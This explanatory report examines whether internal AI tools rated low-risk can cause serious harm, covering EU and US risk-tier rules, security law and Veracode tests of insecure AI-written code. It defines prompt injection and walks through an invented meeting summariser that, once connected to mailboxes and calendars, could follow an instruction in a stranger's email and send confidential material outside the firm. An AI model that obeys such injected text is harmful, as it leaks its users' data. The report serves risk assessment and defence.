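# Can internal AI tools rated low-risk lead to high-impact harm?

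## What are internal AI tools, and what does calling one low-risk mean?

An internal AI tool is an AI system that an organisation's staff use for their work and that the organisation does not offer to the public. Typical examples help programmers write software or summarise long documents and meetings. Many organisations, and some governments, sort AI systems into risk tiers that set how many checks a system must pass. Internal tools usually fall into the lowest tier because they do not decide who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. But some can read a company's entire correspondence or run commands on its computers, and whether tools in the lowest tier could cause serious harm is an open question.

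### Four tools in an ordinary firm

An insurance broker with a few hundred staff might use four kinds of internal AI tool. Its programmers have a coding assistant, which suggests, writes or changes software. The assistant reads the file on the programmer's screen, and often the firm's whole repository (the shared store of its code). Everyone else has a summariser, which reads documents, emails or meeting transcripts and returns a shorter account. An internal search assistant answers questions about, for instance, the parental leave policy, and has to read a great many of the firm's files to do so. Neither the search assistant nor a basic summariser changes anything. The help-desk tool reads requests for technical support and drafts replies. If the firm allows it, the tool also acts on those requests, by resetting a password or adding someone to a shared folder.

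Coding assistants vary most in what they can change. Code completion has existed for at least 30 years, according to *Generative AI in Software Development*, a report from eu-LISA, the EU agency that runs large IT systems for security and justice. In 2020, IntelliCode Compose introduced a language model trained on 1.2 billion lines of code. Chat interfaces followed, then tools that could take in a whole repository, and from early 2025 agents such as Claude Code. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions through other software, whereas a plain assistant only produces text. A programmer describes a task in ordinary language, the agent plans and carries out the steps, and the programmer reviews the result. To do this, the agent needs access to the computer's files, the web and the shell, the text window from which a user can run almost any command. A firm may well list both the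 autocomplete and the agent in its software inventory as "coding assistant".

Use of AI at work is widespread, but most people do not yet use it daily. In August 2026, 53% of US employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Daily use was 44% in the technology industry and 29% in finance. Most of it is office work. In the second quarter, 51% of workers who use AI used it for writing and editing, 49% for search or research and 16% for help with code, according to Gallup figures in Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026).

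In August, 49% of employees said that their employer had brought in AI, fewer than the 53% who were using it. Some of the gap will be people who do not know what their employer has bought, since one in five were unsure in Kemp's figures. Others are probably using tools that nobody at the firm has listed, so those tools have no risk tier.

The numbers are far higher among programmers. In JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. JetBrains sells such tools, but it weighted the answers to account for respondents' familiarity with its products. A survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked different questions of a different group and found that 66% of AI users worked with coding agents (*The results of the 2026 Developer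 Survey are here!*, 2026). Daily use of agents at work rose from 14% in 2025 to 37% in April 2026, according to Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026).

Programmers mostly keep these tools away from production, meaning the live systems that customers depend on. Stack Overflow found that when programmers develop with AI, 67% use it to generate code in areas they know, 61% to find bugs, and 20% to deploy, operate or repair live systems. That 20% is still a lot of people, and because the question was about tasks, the answers don't show how many of the other tools could affect a live system if something went wrong.

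### Why most tools get little scrutiny

One reason to sort AI tools into risk tiers is that reviewers have limited time. The US federal government listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, more than double the 1,757 listed a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of these, and that summarisation and chatbots were among the common types. If, for illustration, a careful review took one person two weeks, the full list would take one reviewer about 140 years.

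The White House Office of Management and Budget, which sets the rules for federal agencies' use of AI, told agencies in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) to keep risk management in proportion to the risk they anticipate from a system's intended use. For the uses that matter most by its criteria, it requires testing before launch, a written impact assessment examined by an independent reviewer, continued monitoring, training for operators, and a way for people to appeal. Doing all of this for a tool that tidies up meeting notes would waste effort and take reviewers away from the system that helps decide who gets a benefit. This is a good argument for basing scrutiny on intended use, and the risks of flawed code or leaked data don't refute it. Any replacement for purpose-based tiers would also have to leave most tools with little scrutiny.

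Individual programmers do a rough version of the same sorting. In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 48% of respondents trusted AI output when they could easily verify it, 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only, and 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions. The question covered only the output, not what the tool could open or run in the background.

A low-risk label means that an organisation has put a tool in its lowest risk tier, or in a group that it exempts from individual review. Often somebody has read a description of the tool's purpose and judged that a closer look was not worth the time, without anyone having examined the tool and found it safe.

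### Some terms from computer security

Most of the ways in which a modest tool can do large damage are old problems in computer security, and they have settled names.

- A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. A hotel lock that opens for any guest's card has one.
- A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a system that its holder may enter. It works like an office badge: the door opens for whoever is carrying it, including a thief.
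- Permissions are what a tool or person may read, change or run. A cleaner who looks after the lobby but carries a key to every room has more permissions than the job needs.
- Prompt injection is text that someone places in material an AI tool reads, and that the tool then treats as an instruction. Imagine a new clerk whose job is to sort the post, who opens a letter containing the words "pay this bill today" and pays it. Language models are open to this because they take their input in ordinary language, as eu-LISA explains, and instructions and reading matter arrive in the same form.
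- A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software or services they trust. A poisoner who gets into the flour mill has no need to break into the bakeries.

An AI tool that suggests a recipe produces text, while one that then orders the ingredients with its owner's bank card is an agent. A bad suggestion from the first tool does no harm until a person acts on it.

### Purpose and reach

The argument that low-risk labels can hide serious harm has three steps:

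1. Risk tiers follow what a tool is for. Both the American rules and the EU's AI Act lean heavily on intended use, though their legal tests differ in detail.
2. Harm also depends on what the tool can reach, and on what people build from its output.
3. So a tool can be rightly low by purpose and dangerous by reach.

The last step includes the word "rightly" because a tool can be rated low-risk without anyone making a mistake or gaming the form. A summariser's purpose is to summarise, so an honest official who applies a purpose test will give it the lowest risk rating.

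A tool's reach can lead to harm in three ways. The first is through flawed code. If a programmer accepts a suggestion without noticing that it contains a vulnerability, and the code goes into a product, every customer who installs the product gets the flaw too. The assistant needs no special access for this to happen. The second is through leaked data. Confidential material that the tool takes in can reach people who should not have it, through an answer to the wrong colleague or through the supplier's records. Most large suppliers let business customers keep their data out of model training, according to eu-LISA, but suppliers may still store logs that include prompts and pieces of code. The third is through the access the tool itself has. An agent with credentials and broad permissions can do damage by mistake, and an attacker who gains control of it can use all of its access. These routes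 can combine, because an attacker can also use a leaked credential to get in. eu-LISA similarly divides the security risks of coding assistants into an output layer, a data layer and an agent layer, and treats each as needing its own defences.

The first two steps are fairly easy to accept, but they establish less than they seem to. Besides AI tiers, an organisation will usually have a security team, rules on who may see which files, and contracts with suppliers, and these still apply to a tool with a low AI label. The Office of Management and Budget left the government's general policies on information systems in force alongside its AI rules. If those other controls work, an AI tier can cover only whether a system treats people fairly and safely, and the people who already manage access can decide what the system is able to reach. The label becomes a problem only if it changes what someone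 does, for example if a security team skips its own review because the AI form came back "low". The label may also have made no difference, because a full review would have missed the flaw too. Incidents can help to settle this if one asks what label each tool carried and whether a different label would have led anybody to look.

### An invented example

In this invented example, a firm buys a meeting summariser in January. An employee uploads a transcript and gets back a page of decisions and tasks. On the firm's form for new AI tools, someone gives the purpose as "summarise internal meetings" and answers no to the question of whether the tool makes decisions about people. The firm labels the tool low-risk, which is correct on the facts in January. The tool sees one transcript at a time and can't send anything anywhere, so the worst likely outcomes are a garbled task list or the exposure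 of one meeting.

By April, users are complaining that the summaries lack context. For example, when someone in a meeting mentions "the Henderson contract", the tool has no information about it. An administrator connects the tool to the staff's mailboxes and shared files, which takes a few minutes and makes the summaries much better. In June, the firm gives it access to the calendar and permission to send invitations, so that it can arrange the follow-up meetings it lists.

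The purpose on the form is still accurate, so nobody files a new form. Each change since January was a sensible response to a reasonable request, but the tool can now read years of correspondence, along with any contracts and salary files in the shared folders. Anyone can now put text in front of it by emailing an employee. It can also now send messages out of the firm, because a calendar invitation is a message. If it treats a line in a stranger's email as an instruction, it could send confidential material to someone outside the firm.

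A firm could catch this by reviewing tools again when their permissions change, or by scoring them on access from the start. The Office of Management and Budget requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant modifications, but only as part of an impact assessment, which is mandatory only for uses in its top class. A tool first rated low-risk gets no such assessment, so no review is scheduled that could reveal a later change.

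### What counts as high-impact harm

High-impact harm here means damage far beyond the tool's user and task, where many organisations are hit, an essential service stops, or sensitive data is lost on a large scale. A summary that makes a manager miss a deadline does not qualify. Neither does an agent that deletes a small firm's internal database, unless the loss stops a service that people depend on or exposes a great many records. The definition has no numerical threshold, so some borderline cases will require judgement.

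The US government's term "high-impact AI" refers to a use of AI, whereas high-impact harm is harm that has happened or might happen. The Office of Management and Budget defines high-impact AI as AI whose output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a significant effect on interests such as civil rights, access to employment, health or critical infrastructure. Agencies normally apply the term before anything has gone wrong. A tool that ranks job applicants can be high-impact AI for years without causing damage on the scale described above.

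The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a tool rated not high-impact could still lead to serious harm. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (August 2026) considers a tool that summarises applicants' documents generally not high-impact, so long as an official independently reviews the underlying record and decides on that basis. It adds that other duties still apply, including the duty to process applicants' data only in agency-authorised tools. The rating is reasonable as a judgement about who makes the hiring decision. But the same tool may hold the personal histories of everyone who applied, and an official's review of each file doesn't prevent someone from stealing them all.

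## How do laws and official frameworks decide which AI tools are low-risk?

The EU and the US government have tests only for the AI uses that worry them most, so a tool that meets none of those tests is low-risk by default. The EU's tests are in the AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The European Parliament's research note *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) includes a diagram of the Act as a pyramid, with banned practices at the top, then high-risk systems, then systems with transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine. Most internal tools belong in the bottom layer, "minimal-to-no risk", which the diagram marks as not regulated.

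### Article 6 of the AI Act

Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. The provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, first judges whether it is high-risk, under the supervision of public authorities. A firm that builds a tool for its own staff is also a provider. *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains how the European Commission, the EU's executive, interprets the article.

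A provider first checks whether its AI system is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. Under Article 6(1), such a system is high-risk if an outside body has to assess the product. In July 2026 the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amends the Act, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that only assists users, saves time or adds convenience does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

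The wording about failure is the closest Article 6 comes to testing a system's consequences rather than its purpose. But it matters only for regulated products and some critical infrastructure, and the theft of a million salary records would not endanger anyone's safety in the ordinary sense. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) advises businesses that the change may justify treating some systems as not high-risk.

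A system outside regulated products can still be high-risk under Article 6(2) if its purpose is listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers certain uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A use that is not listed is not high-risk, even if it closely resembles a listed use. For this step, the European Commission calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant". Putting a human in charge of the system does not change whether its purpose is on the list. The provider defines the purpose through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and must classify the system before launch.

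Article 6(3) then lets a provider take a listed system out of the high-risk class, if the system is meant to do one of four things:

- Perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade each child is applying for.
- Improve the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in a final report.
- Detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
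- Prepare for an assessment, for example by finding the legal provisions that an official will need when deciding on a benefit claim.

A system needs to meet only one of these conditions to qualify for the exception. The European Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, but it also says that there is no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous, and that some risks may remain. The exception does not apply if the system does profiling, which means evaluating personal aspects of someone, such as their reliability or performance at work. It also does not apply if the system is part of a larger system whose combined output materially influences a decision about an individual.

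The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, confirm that a provider using an exception must document its assessment before launch and register the system in an EU database. The regulation shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. A tool whose purpose was never on the Annex III list, such as an ordinary coding assistant, needs neither the assessment nor the registration. The only low-risk systems authorities can look up are therefore those with a listed purpose whose providers used an exception.

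### A coding assistant and a summariser under Article 6

The coding assistant is an AI system because it infers from its input what code to produce. It is not a component of a regulated product, even at a company that makes heart monitors, because only the code it produces goes into the monitor. The monitor still has to pass its own safety assessment. Writing software is not one of the uses listed in Annex III. The assistant is therefore not high-risk, and its provider doesn't need an exception.

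These steps lead to the same result for autocomplete and for an agent that can run commands with the programmer's credentials, because none of them depends directly on what a tool can open, change or run.

A coding agent could arguably count as high-risk in at least one case. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, and a water company might let a coding agent change the software that controls its pumps. The agent's failure could endanger people, so it might be a safety component under the new definition. However, the stronger reading seems to be that Annex III doesn't cover the agent, because it applies to systems that the provider intends for a listed use, and the provider of a coding agent sells it for writing software. The water company could then take on the provider's duties under Article 25, which applies when an organisation changes a system's intended purpose so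 that it becomes high-risk.

A summariser for staff meetings is also low-risk, for the same reasons as the coding assistant. But if an immigration office used it to help officials examine visa applications, that use would be on the Annex III list, and the provider would need one of the four exceptions. In the European Commission's example, a tool that handles visa files may turn scans into text, put documents into fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It may not rank documents in a way that evaluates them, hide any, label them as more or less useful, or suggest next steps. A summary is hard to fit within those limits, because summarising means choosing what to leave out.

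The same software with the same permissions can therefore be low-risk in one office and high-risk in another. A purpose test is meant to work this way, because a bad summary of a visa file could lead to someone losing their right to enter a country. The drawback is that the classification does not change when only the permissions do. If a firm connects its meeting summariser to every mailbox, Article 25 does not apply, because the tool's purpose is still to summarise.

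Under the draft guidelines, the European Commission would assess AI systems that work together, including agentic systems, as one system, so that a provider can't split a hiring tool into harmless-looking parts and exempt each part. But the linked actions must together serve a high-risk purpose. A group of agents that reads a bug report, rewrites the code and installs it on a live server has no such purpose, even if it could take the whole service down.

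### Tools marketed for everything

Providers sell many office assistants as help with any kind of work. Under paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit or exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose. The system would then be high-risk, particularly where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service would not help a provider whose advertising shows, for example, a manager using the assistant to compare job applicants.

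This could move many everyday assistants out of the lowest tier, but for reasons that have little to do with their access. A general assistant would become high-risk because somebody might use it to rank job applicants, not because it can read the company's mail. The provider could return it to the lower tier by limiting its uses clearly and consistently in all its materials, without removing any permissions. A specialised coding agent would avoid the problem because its maker advertises it for code. Any extra scrutiny that paragraph 12 brings to tools with wide access would therefore be mostly incidental.

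The guidelines are also still a draft. The European Commission notes that they are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy (2026), which sells compliance software, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. No final version appears to have come out by early December, so the paragraph could still change.

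The duties for high-risk systems are not in force either. They were due to start in August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and in August 2027 for regulated products. The European Union has postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because of a shortage of technical standards. According to the European Parliament, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. A system already on the market when the duties start will have to meet them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

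An incident in 2025 or 2026 is hard to blame on the AI Act's tiers, because a high-risk rating would not yet have obliged anyone to carry out the extra checks. A firm may have copied the tiers into its own policies and skipped a review because of them, but that would be the firm's decision.

### High-impact AI in the US government

US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, the rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) that divide AI uses into high-impact and everything else. The test, as already noted, is whether the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions. Those must have a legal, material, binding or significant effect on at least one of these:

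1. the privacy, civil rights or civil liberties of a person or organisation
2. their access to programmes such as schooling, housing, jobs, credit and insurance
3. their access to government services or resources that are critical
4. people's health and safety
5. public safety or critical infrastructure
6. strategic assets or resources, including information that the government has marked as sensitive or classified

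As in the EU, a use stays in the class even if a person oversees the decision. The memorandum adds 15 categories in which OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision or action. An official who concludes that a use in one of these categories is not high-impact must notify the agency's Chief AI Officer in writing. The officer can reverse an earlier decision and move a use into the high-impact class at any time, including when a tool's impact has grown since it was rated.

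One of the 15 categories covers designing, building or testing things whose failure would put safety at significant risk, including computer systems and public infrastructure. A coding assistant that writes air traffic control software could fall into this category, if the agency relies on its output heavily enough. The American test can therefore cover a coding assistant because of what it helps build, which is generally not possible under Article 6.

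The definition mentions sensitive and classified information, but it doesn't usually cover a tool that summarises files containing it. The definition depends on what people do with the output, and a summary of a sensitive report is not usually a basis for deciding what happens to the report. OMB also defines "risks from the use of AI" as risks from decisions and actions, and explicitly excludes risks to the privacy, security and confidentiality of data that people put into AI models. Deliberate manipulation of an AI system counts only insofar as it affects a decision or action. The memorandum's definition of AI risk therefore largely omits data leaks, one of the three routes to serious harm.

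OMB appears to have considered data leaks. In the same memorandum, it tells agencies to update their cybersecurity and privacy policies for AI and to write a policy on acceptable use of generative AI. It also advises them to seek contract terms that protect their data from unauthorised disclosure. These measures apply whether or not a use is high-impact.

### The federal inventory

Agencies must also list their uses of AI every year. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) names 20 common uses that an agency may report collectively, because OMB decided that separate reports on every commercial off-the-shelf tool would be impracticable. The agency certifies on a form that these uses exist, and mentions each one only once even if it occurs in dozens of offices. High-impact uses still need individual reports, even if they resemble one of the 20.

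The 20 uses include generating code, summarising long reports, searching an agency's information and managing help-desk tickets, which together cover all four tools at the invented insurance broker. They also include sorting incoming email, booking travel, unlocking a phone by face recognition, cataloguing items in a storeroom, and managing or implementing security controls for information systems. A tool that does the last of these may be able to weaken an agency's defences, while one that catalogues a storeroom can at worst get the inventory wrong.

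Individually reported uses have up to 23 fields to fill in, though not every field applies to every use. High-impact uses in full operation have nine more. The fields that matter most here are these:

| What the agency must tell OMB | Collective report | Individual report | Individual report, high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| That this kind of use exists | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who supplied the system | No | Yes | Yes |
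| Whether the use has a security authorisation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether it involves personal data that the agency holds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whether anyone tested it before launch | No | No | Yes |
| Whether anyone reviewed it independently | No | No | Yes |
| Whether the agency monitors its performance and security | No | No | Yes |

When an agency reports a code generator on the collective list, it does not have to tell OMB which product it uses, whether that product has a security authorisation or whether it handles personal data. The public cannot find this information in the inventory either. The inventory has no field specifically for recording which systems a tool can change or which credentials it holds, even for high-impact uses. Agencies report "generating code" whether their programmers use autocomplete or agents, so the entry does not show which kind of tool is in use.

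Collective reporting is only a paperwork rule, though, and leaving these tools off the longer form does not exempt them from any security check. The list applies to the 2025 inventory, so OMB could change it in later years. The drawback of collective reporting is that if a widely used coding assistant turned out to have a serious flaw, the inventory would not show which agencies had the tool.

### Banks and the British toolkit

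American supervisors expect banks to rate the models they rely on for decisions such as lending by importance, and to check the most important ones most closely. Their current guidance, a 2026 letter called SR 26-2, reportedly excludes generative and agentic AI. If so, a bank's coding agent would have no rating under that guidance, and the bank would have to rely on its general rules for security and suppliers. The exclusion would not mean that supervisors had judged these tools safe.

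UK Government Communications' *The Mitigating 'Hidden' AI Risks Toolkit* (2025) argues that routine office tools deserve more attention. It was written by the team that built Assist, a writing assistant for communications staff that has supported work in more than 200 government organisations. The team expects AI to follow a similar pattern to aviation, where by its figures 60 to 80% of accidents come from small and less visible problems, such as poor maintenance or miscommunication between pilots. Deepfakes get attention because their misuse is easy to foresee. When an employee uses AI to write a report and forgets to check it, the mistake is likely to go unnoticed until it becomes a crisis.

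In one of the team's examples, an analyst under time pressure copies an assistant's mistaken findings into a briefing on a new policy. Colleagues cite the briefing, and the error spreads through the organisation before anyone finds it. The team also doubts that human review will catch such problems, since reviewers may lack the time, expertise or authority to challenge what they read. It cites research on judges who reviewed algorithmic bail recommendations, in which 90% of the judges' overrides introduced more bias. Bail decisions differ greatly from meeting notes, but the finding gives reason to question any rule that rates a tool as safer because an official will check its output.

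The toolkit is weaker evidence for high-impact harm. Its examples are thought experiments, because the team had few real cases to learn from. Most of the risks it covers are behavioural and organisational, such as burnout, overconfidence and badly planned job cuts. Only a few bear on security, such as a user in a hurry who pastes text without considering whether it is confidential. The team makes a reasonable case that organisations overlook ordinary tools, but the toolkit does little to support the further claim that these tools can cause damage across many organisations.

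### Security and data-protection law still applies

The main reply to worries about the lowest tier is that other laws and policies still apply to a tool rated low-risk under the AI Act or M-25-21. The Office of Management and Budget's general policies remain in force. The amended AI Act explicitly leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) unaffected, apart from limited provisions on correcting bias and on supervised testing.

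In the US government, an information system needs an authorisation to operate. Somebody assesses its security controls, and a senior official formally accepts the risk of running it. This requirement applies to the system that a coding assistant runs on, even if the inventory lists the assistant only as "generating code". A possible weakness is that one authorisation can cover a large system containing many tools. If an agency adds an assistant to a system it authorised years earlier, the protection depends on whether anyone decides that the addition needs assessing.

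The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and water to manage their cybersecurity risks. Their measures must cover access control, supplier security, and the safe development and maintenance of software, which together relate to all three routes to harm. Organisations must also send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. These requirements don't depend on the AI Act's tiers. But NIS2 mainly covers medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists, so it may not cover a small software company whose code runs in thousands of other firms. If it covers that company's customers, they would have to consider the company when managing supplier security.

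The GDPR applies to nearly every organisation that handles personal data in the EU. It requires security appropriate to the risk, and a written impact assessment where processing is likely to put people's rights at high risk. The organisation must review that assessment when the risk changes, whereas the AI form in the invented meeting-summariser example did not require a review. The GDPR focuses on personal data, and the summariser was processing far more of it once the firm had connected the tool to staff mailboxes. The GDPR does not cover source code or trade secrets that contain no personal data.

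The Commission's proposed amendments to NIS2 and the GDPR were still under negotiation in summer 2026, according to White & Case.

Low-risk tools are exempt from the cybersecurity requirements that Article 15 of the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, but this may make little difference. Another EU law, Regulation 2024/2847, sets essential cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, and most of it applies from December 2027. The EU accepts that a high-risk AI system meets Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential requirements of this regulation and has the declaration to prove it. Low-risk tools that count as products with digital elements must meet the same essential requirements.

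The reply is right about the law, but it is less certain that it describes what happens inside organisations. Much of this law requires "appropriate" measures and leaves each organisation to decide what is appropriate. A security officer with forty new tools to assess has to decide where to start, and an obvious way to do that is to use the existing ratings, which already label most of the tools low-risk.

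## How often do AI models write insecure code when tested?

In Veracode's latest test (2026), AI models wrote code with a known security flaw in 38% of tasks, down from 45% in mid-2025. Veracode sells software for finding such flaws. Every task has both a safe and an unsafe solution, so these percentages measure how often models fail at security-sensitive work, not how much AI-written code is flawed. Flawed code is the only route to serious harm that requires no special access.

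### How a test works

A test gives a model a programming task that can be solved safely or unsafely, and a checker decides whether the model's answer is safe. Suppose a shop's website lets customers look up an order by typing its number, which the program passes to a database. If the program pastes whatever the customer types straight into the database command, a visitor who types part of a command instead of a number may get back everybody's orders. Programmers call this flaw SQL injection, after SQL, the language of database commands. The safe solution is to send the command and the customer's text separately, so that the database treats the text only as data. Both versions show an honest customer the right order, so a programmer who only checks that the feature works won't notice the difference.

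Veracode's *GenAI Code Security Report* (2025) describes a test of 80 such tasks. Each one is a single function with a gap in it and a comment that describes the missing code. The prompt asks the model to fill the gap and does not mention security, because Veracode believes that programmers usually concentrate on what the code should do and don't always realise that a request has security implications. The tasks cover four programming languages and four flaws from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard public list of types of software flaw, with five tasks for each combination. The flaws are:

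- SQL injection.
- Weak cryptography, where the program protects data with an outdated method that attackers can break.
- Cross-site scripting, where a website displays text from outside in a way that lets it run as code in a visitor's browser.
- Log injection, where text from a user goes unfiltered into the program's records, so that someone can forge entries.

Veracode's scanner checks the finished function without running it. A model's security pass rate is the share of tasks in which its code shows none of the flaws tested for.

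Scanners look for risky patterns and try to trace where data comes from. They may wrongly flag a database command whose text no outsider can influence, or miss a flaw for which they have no rule. Veracode limited such mistakes by testing only for flaws that its scanner detects accurately. It left out unsafe file paths, for example, because only someone who knows the application can tell which paths are legitimate. A function can therefore pass while containing a flaw that the test does not cover. The scanner also doesn't check whether the code does its job, so a model could pass the shop task by never querying the database. Veracode examined a small sample by hand and found that this was extremely rare.

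The format also puts models at a disadvantage on half of the tasks, those that test for cross-site scripting and log injection. To prevent these flaws, a programmer has to know which variables hold text from outside, but the model sees only one function and, as Veracode acknowledges, has no way of finding this out. The other tasks don't require this knowledge, because sending the command and the text separately and using strong cryptography are right whatever the rest of the program does. A cautious programmer could clean every variable, but the low scores on cross-site scripting and log injection are partly a result of missing information. A coding agent that can read the whole repository would have more of that information.

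### Test results since 2022

In 2022, Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, on 89 scenarios they wrote around some of the most dangerous flaws on the CWE list. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable, according to a summary in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (Andročec, 2026). The tool they tested is several generations old, but later studies have used the same basic test design.

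Veracode started its series in July 2025 with more than 100 models, whose pass rate averaged 55%. Newer models had become much better at writing code that compiles, but hardly any better at writing safe code, and larger models did no better than small ones. The average was still 55% in Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) and 56% in July 2026, when its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) added 11 new models. In October it reached 62%, across 18 models. According to Vonk's *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first place at 73%, while the weakest models scored between 44% and 50%.

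The 73% score raised the record by one point, which is less than one task on an 80-task test. Veracode's October 2026 announcement implied a five-point gain because it gave the previous high as 68%, the score of GPT-5.5, the leader in July 2026. But in November 2025, Veracode (2025) had described a score of 72%, by OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, as the highest to date. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026), a summary of the July results, also notes that the previous year's leader had scored 72%.

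The two leaders both scored 73%. OpenAI's best score a year earlier was 72%, so it barely improved. No Anthropic model in the October 2025 edition scored above 53%, so Opus 5.5 beat the best of them by about 20 points. Smaller differences between models mean little, because each score has a margin of error of about ten points either way if the 80 tasks are a random sample of those Veracode could have written.

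The average pass rate rose, but the results for each flaw show almost no rise. The table shows the pass rates Veracode published, with the July and October 2026 rates taken from Vonk. The second-to-last row is a simple average of the four rates above it.

| | July 2025 | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | 86% | 86% | 87% | 87% |
| SQL injection | 80% | 82% | 83% | 84% |
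| Cross-site scripting | 14% | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 12% | 13% | 12% | 13% |
| Simple average of the four flaws | 48% | 49% | 49% | 50% |
| Average that Veracode reports | 55% | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Between July and October, models improved noticeably only at avoiding cross-site scripting. The fix for that flaw is almost always the same, and modern web frameworks apply it by default, so Vonk thinks a model trained on enough recent code will use it more often. Log injection has no standard fix, because the programmer has to follow the user's text through the whole application. Chris Wysopal of Veracode, whose comments Vonk cites, does not think the gain on cross-site scripting proves that models can trace data in this way.

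The average pass rate for the four flaws doesn't match the headline pass rate. The test design divides 80 tasks equally among the flaws, so the two figures should be close. In October, the average was 50% and the headline rate was 62%. Since July, the average had risen by about one point and the headline rate by six. Vonk, who noticed the October mismatch, suggests that Veracode may weight the results in some way it hasn't published. The gap was already present in the first edition, and Veracode has not explained it. Code that fails to compile isn't scanned, but that can't explain the gap in 2026, because by then 99.9% of the code compiled.

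The headline matches the leaderboard, since Vonk found that the 18 models' scores average 62.1%. The 20 models listed in October 2025 averaged 56.6%. Models in this test have therefore probably improved by five or six points in a year, though some of the difference may come from a different choice of models.

Veracode has a commercial interest in these results. It uses its own scanner to determine which code fails, and it cites the failures to argue that customers should scan AI-written code. But it also published the improvement, and its numbers are in line with other tests, so there is no strong reason to reject them, though its interpretation of them is weaker.

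### From chosen tasks to all tasks

In its summary of the July results, Veracode estimates that AI now writes about half of all new code and says that "the same 44% failure rate applies to half a codebase." That conclusion does not follow, because Veracode chose only tasks that have an unsafe solution, and most programming tasks probably don't have one.

In a hypothetical example, a firm gives its coding assistant 1,000 tasks in a month. Most are tasks like renaming a button or correcting a date format, and only 5% are security-relevant, meaning the code could introduce one of the tested flaws. If the assistant fails 38% of those 50 tasks, it produces 19 pieces of flawed code, or 1.9% of all its work. A second firm builds payment pages, so 30% of its 1,000 tasks are security-relevant. There, the same assistant produces 114 pieces of flawed code, or 11.4% of its work. The assistant's failure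 rate on security-relevant tasks and its AI risk tier are the same in both firms.

The number of flaws also depends on the model. In the first firm, a model with a 44% pass rate would produce 28 flaws a month, and one with a 73% pass rate would produce about 14.

The actual rate could be higher than 1.9%. Veracode tests for four of the hundreds of flaws on the CWE list, and a model can introduce others in tasks that nobody thought of as security-relevant. But reviewers and scanners will catch some flaws before release, and attackers will have no way to reach some of the rest. Even a low rate could still lead to high-impact harm, since one serious flaw among the 19 could be enough if the firm's product runs in several hundred hospitals.

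### Flaws that ordinary scanners miss

A scanner that misses flaws inflates models' pass rates. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) tried to avoid this problem with a solver, a program that can prove whether any set of numbers meets a given condition. They wrote 500 prompts for security-sensitive tasks, 100 in each of five areas, and gave them to seven models, which produced 3,500 programs. Their checker, COBALT, first searches each program for suspicious patterns. If it can express a suspected flaw as arithmetic, the solver then looks for an input that would trigger it.

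Many of these faults involve numbers that grow too large. To reserve memory for a list, a program multiplies the number of items by the size of each item. A 32-bit number goes back to zero when it passes its maximum, like the odometer of an old car. A huge list can therefore make the program reserve very little memory and then write far past the end of it, which may crash the program or let an attacker take control.

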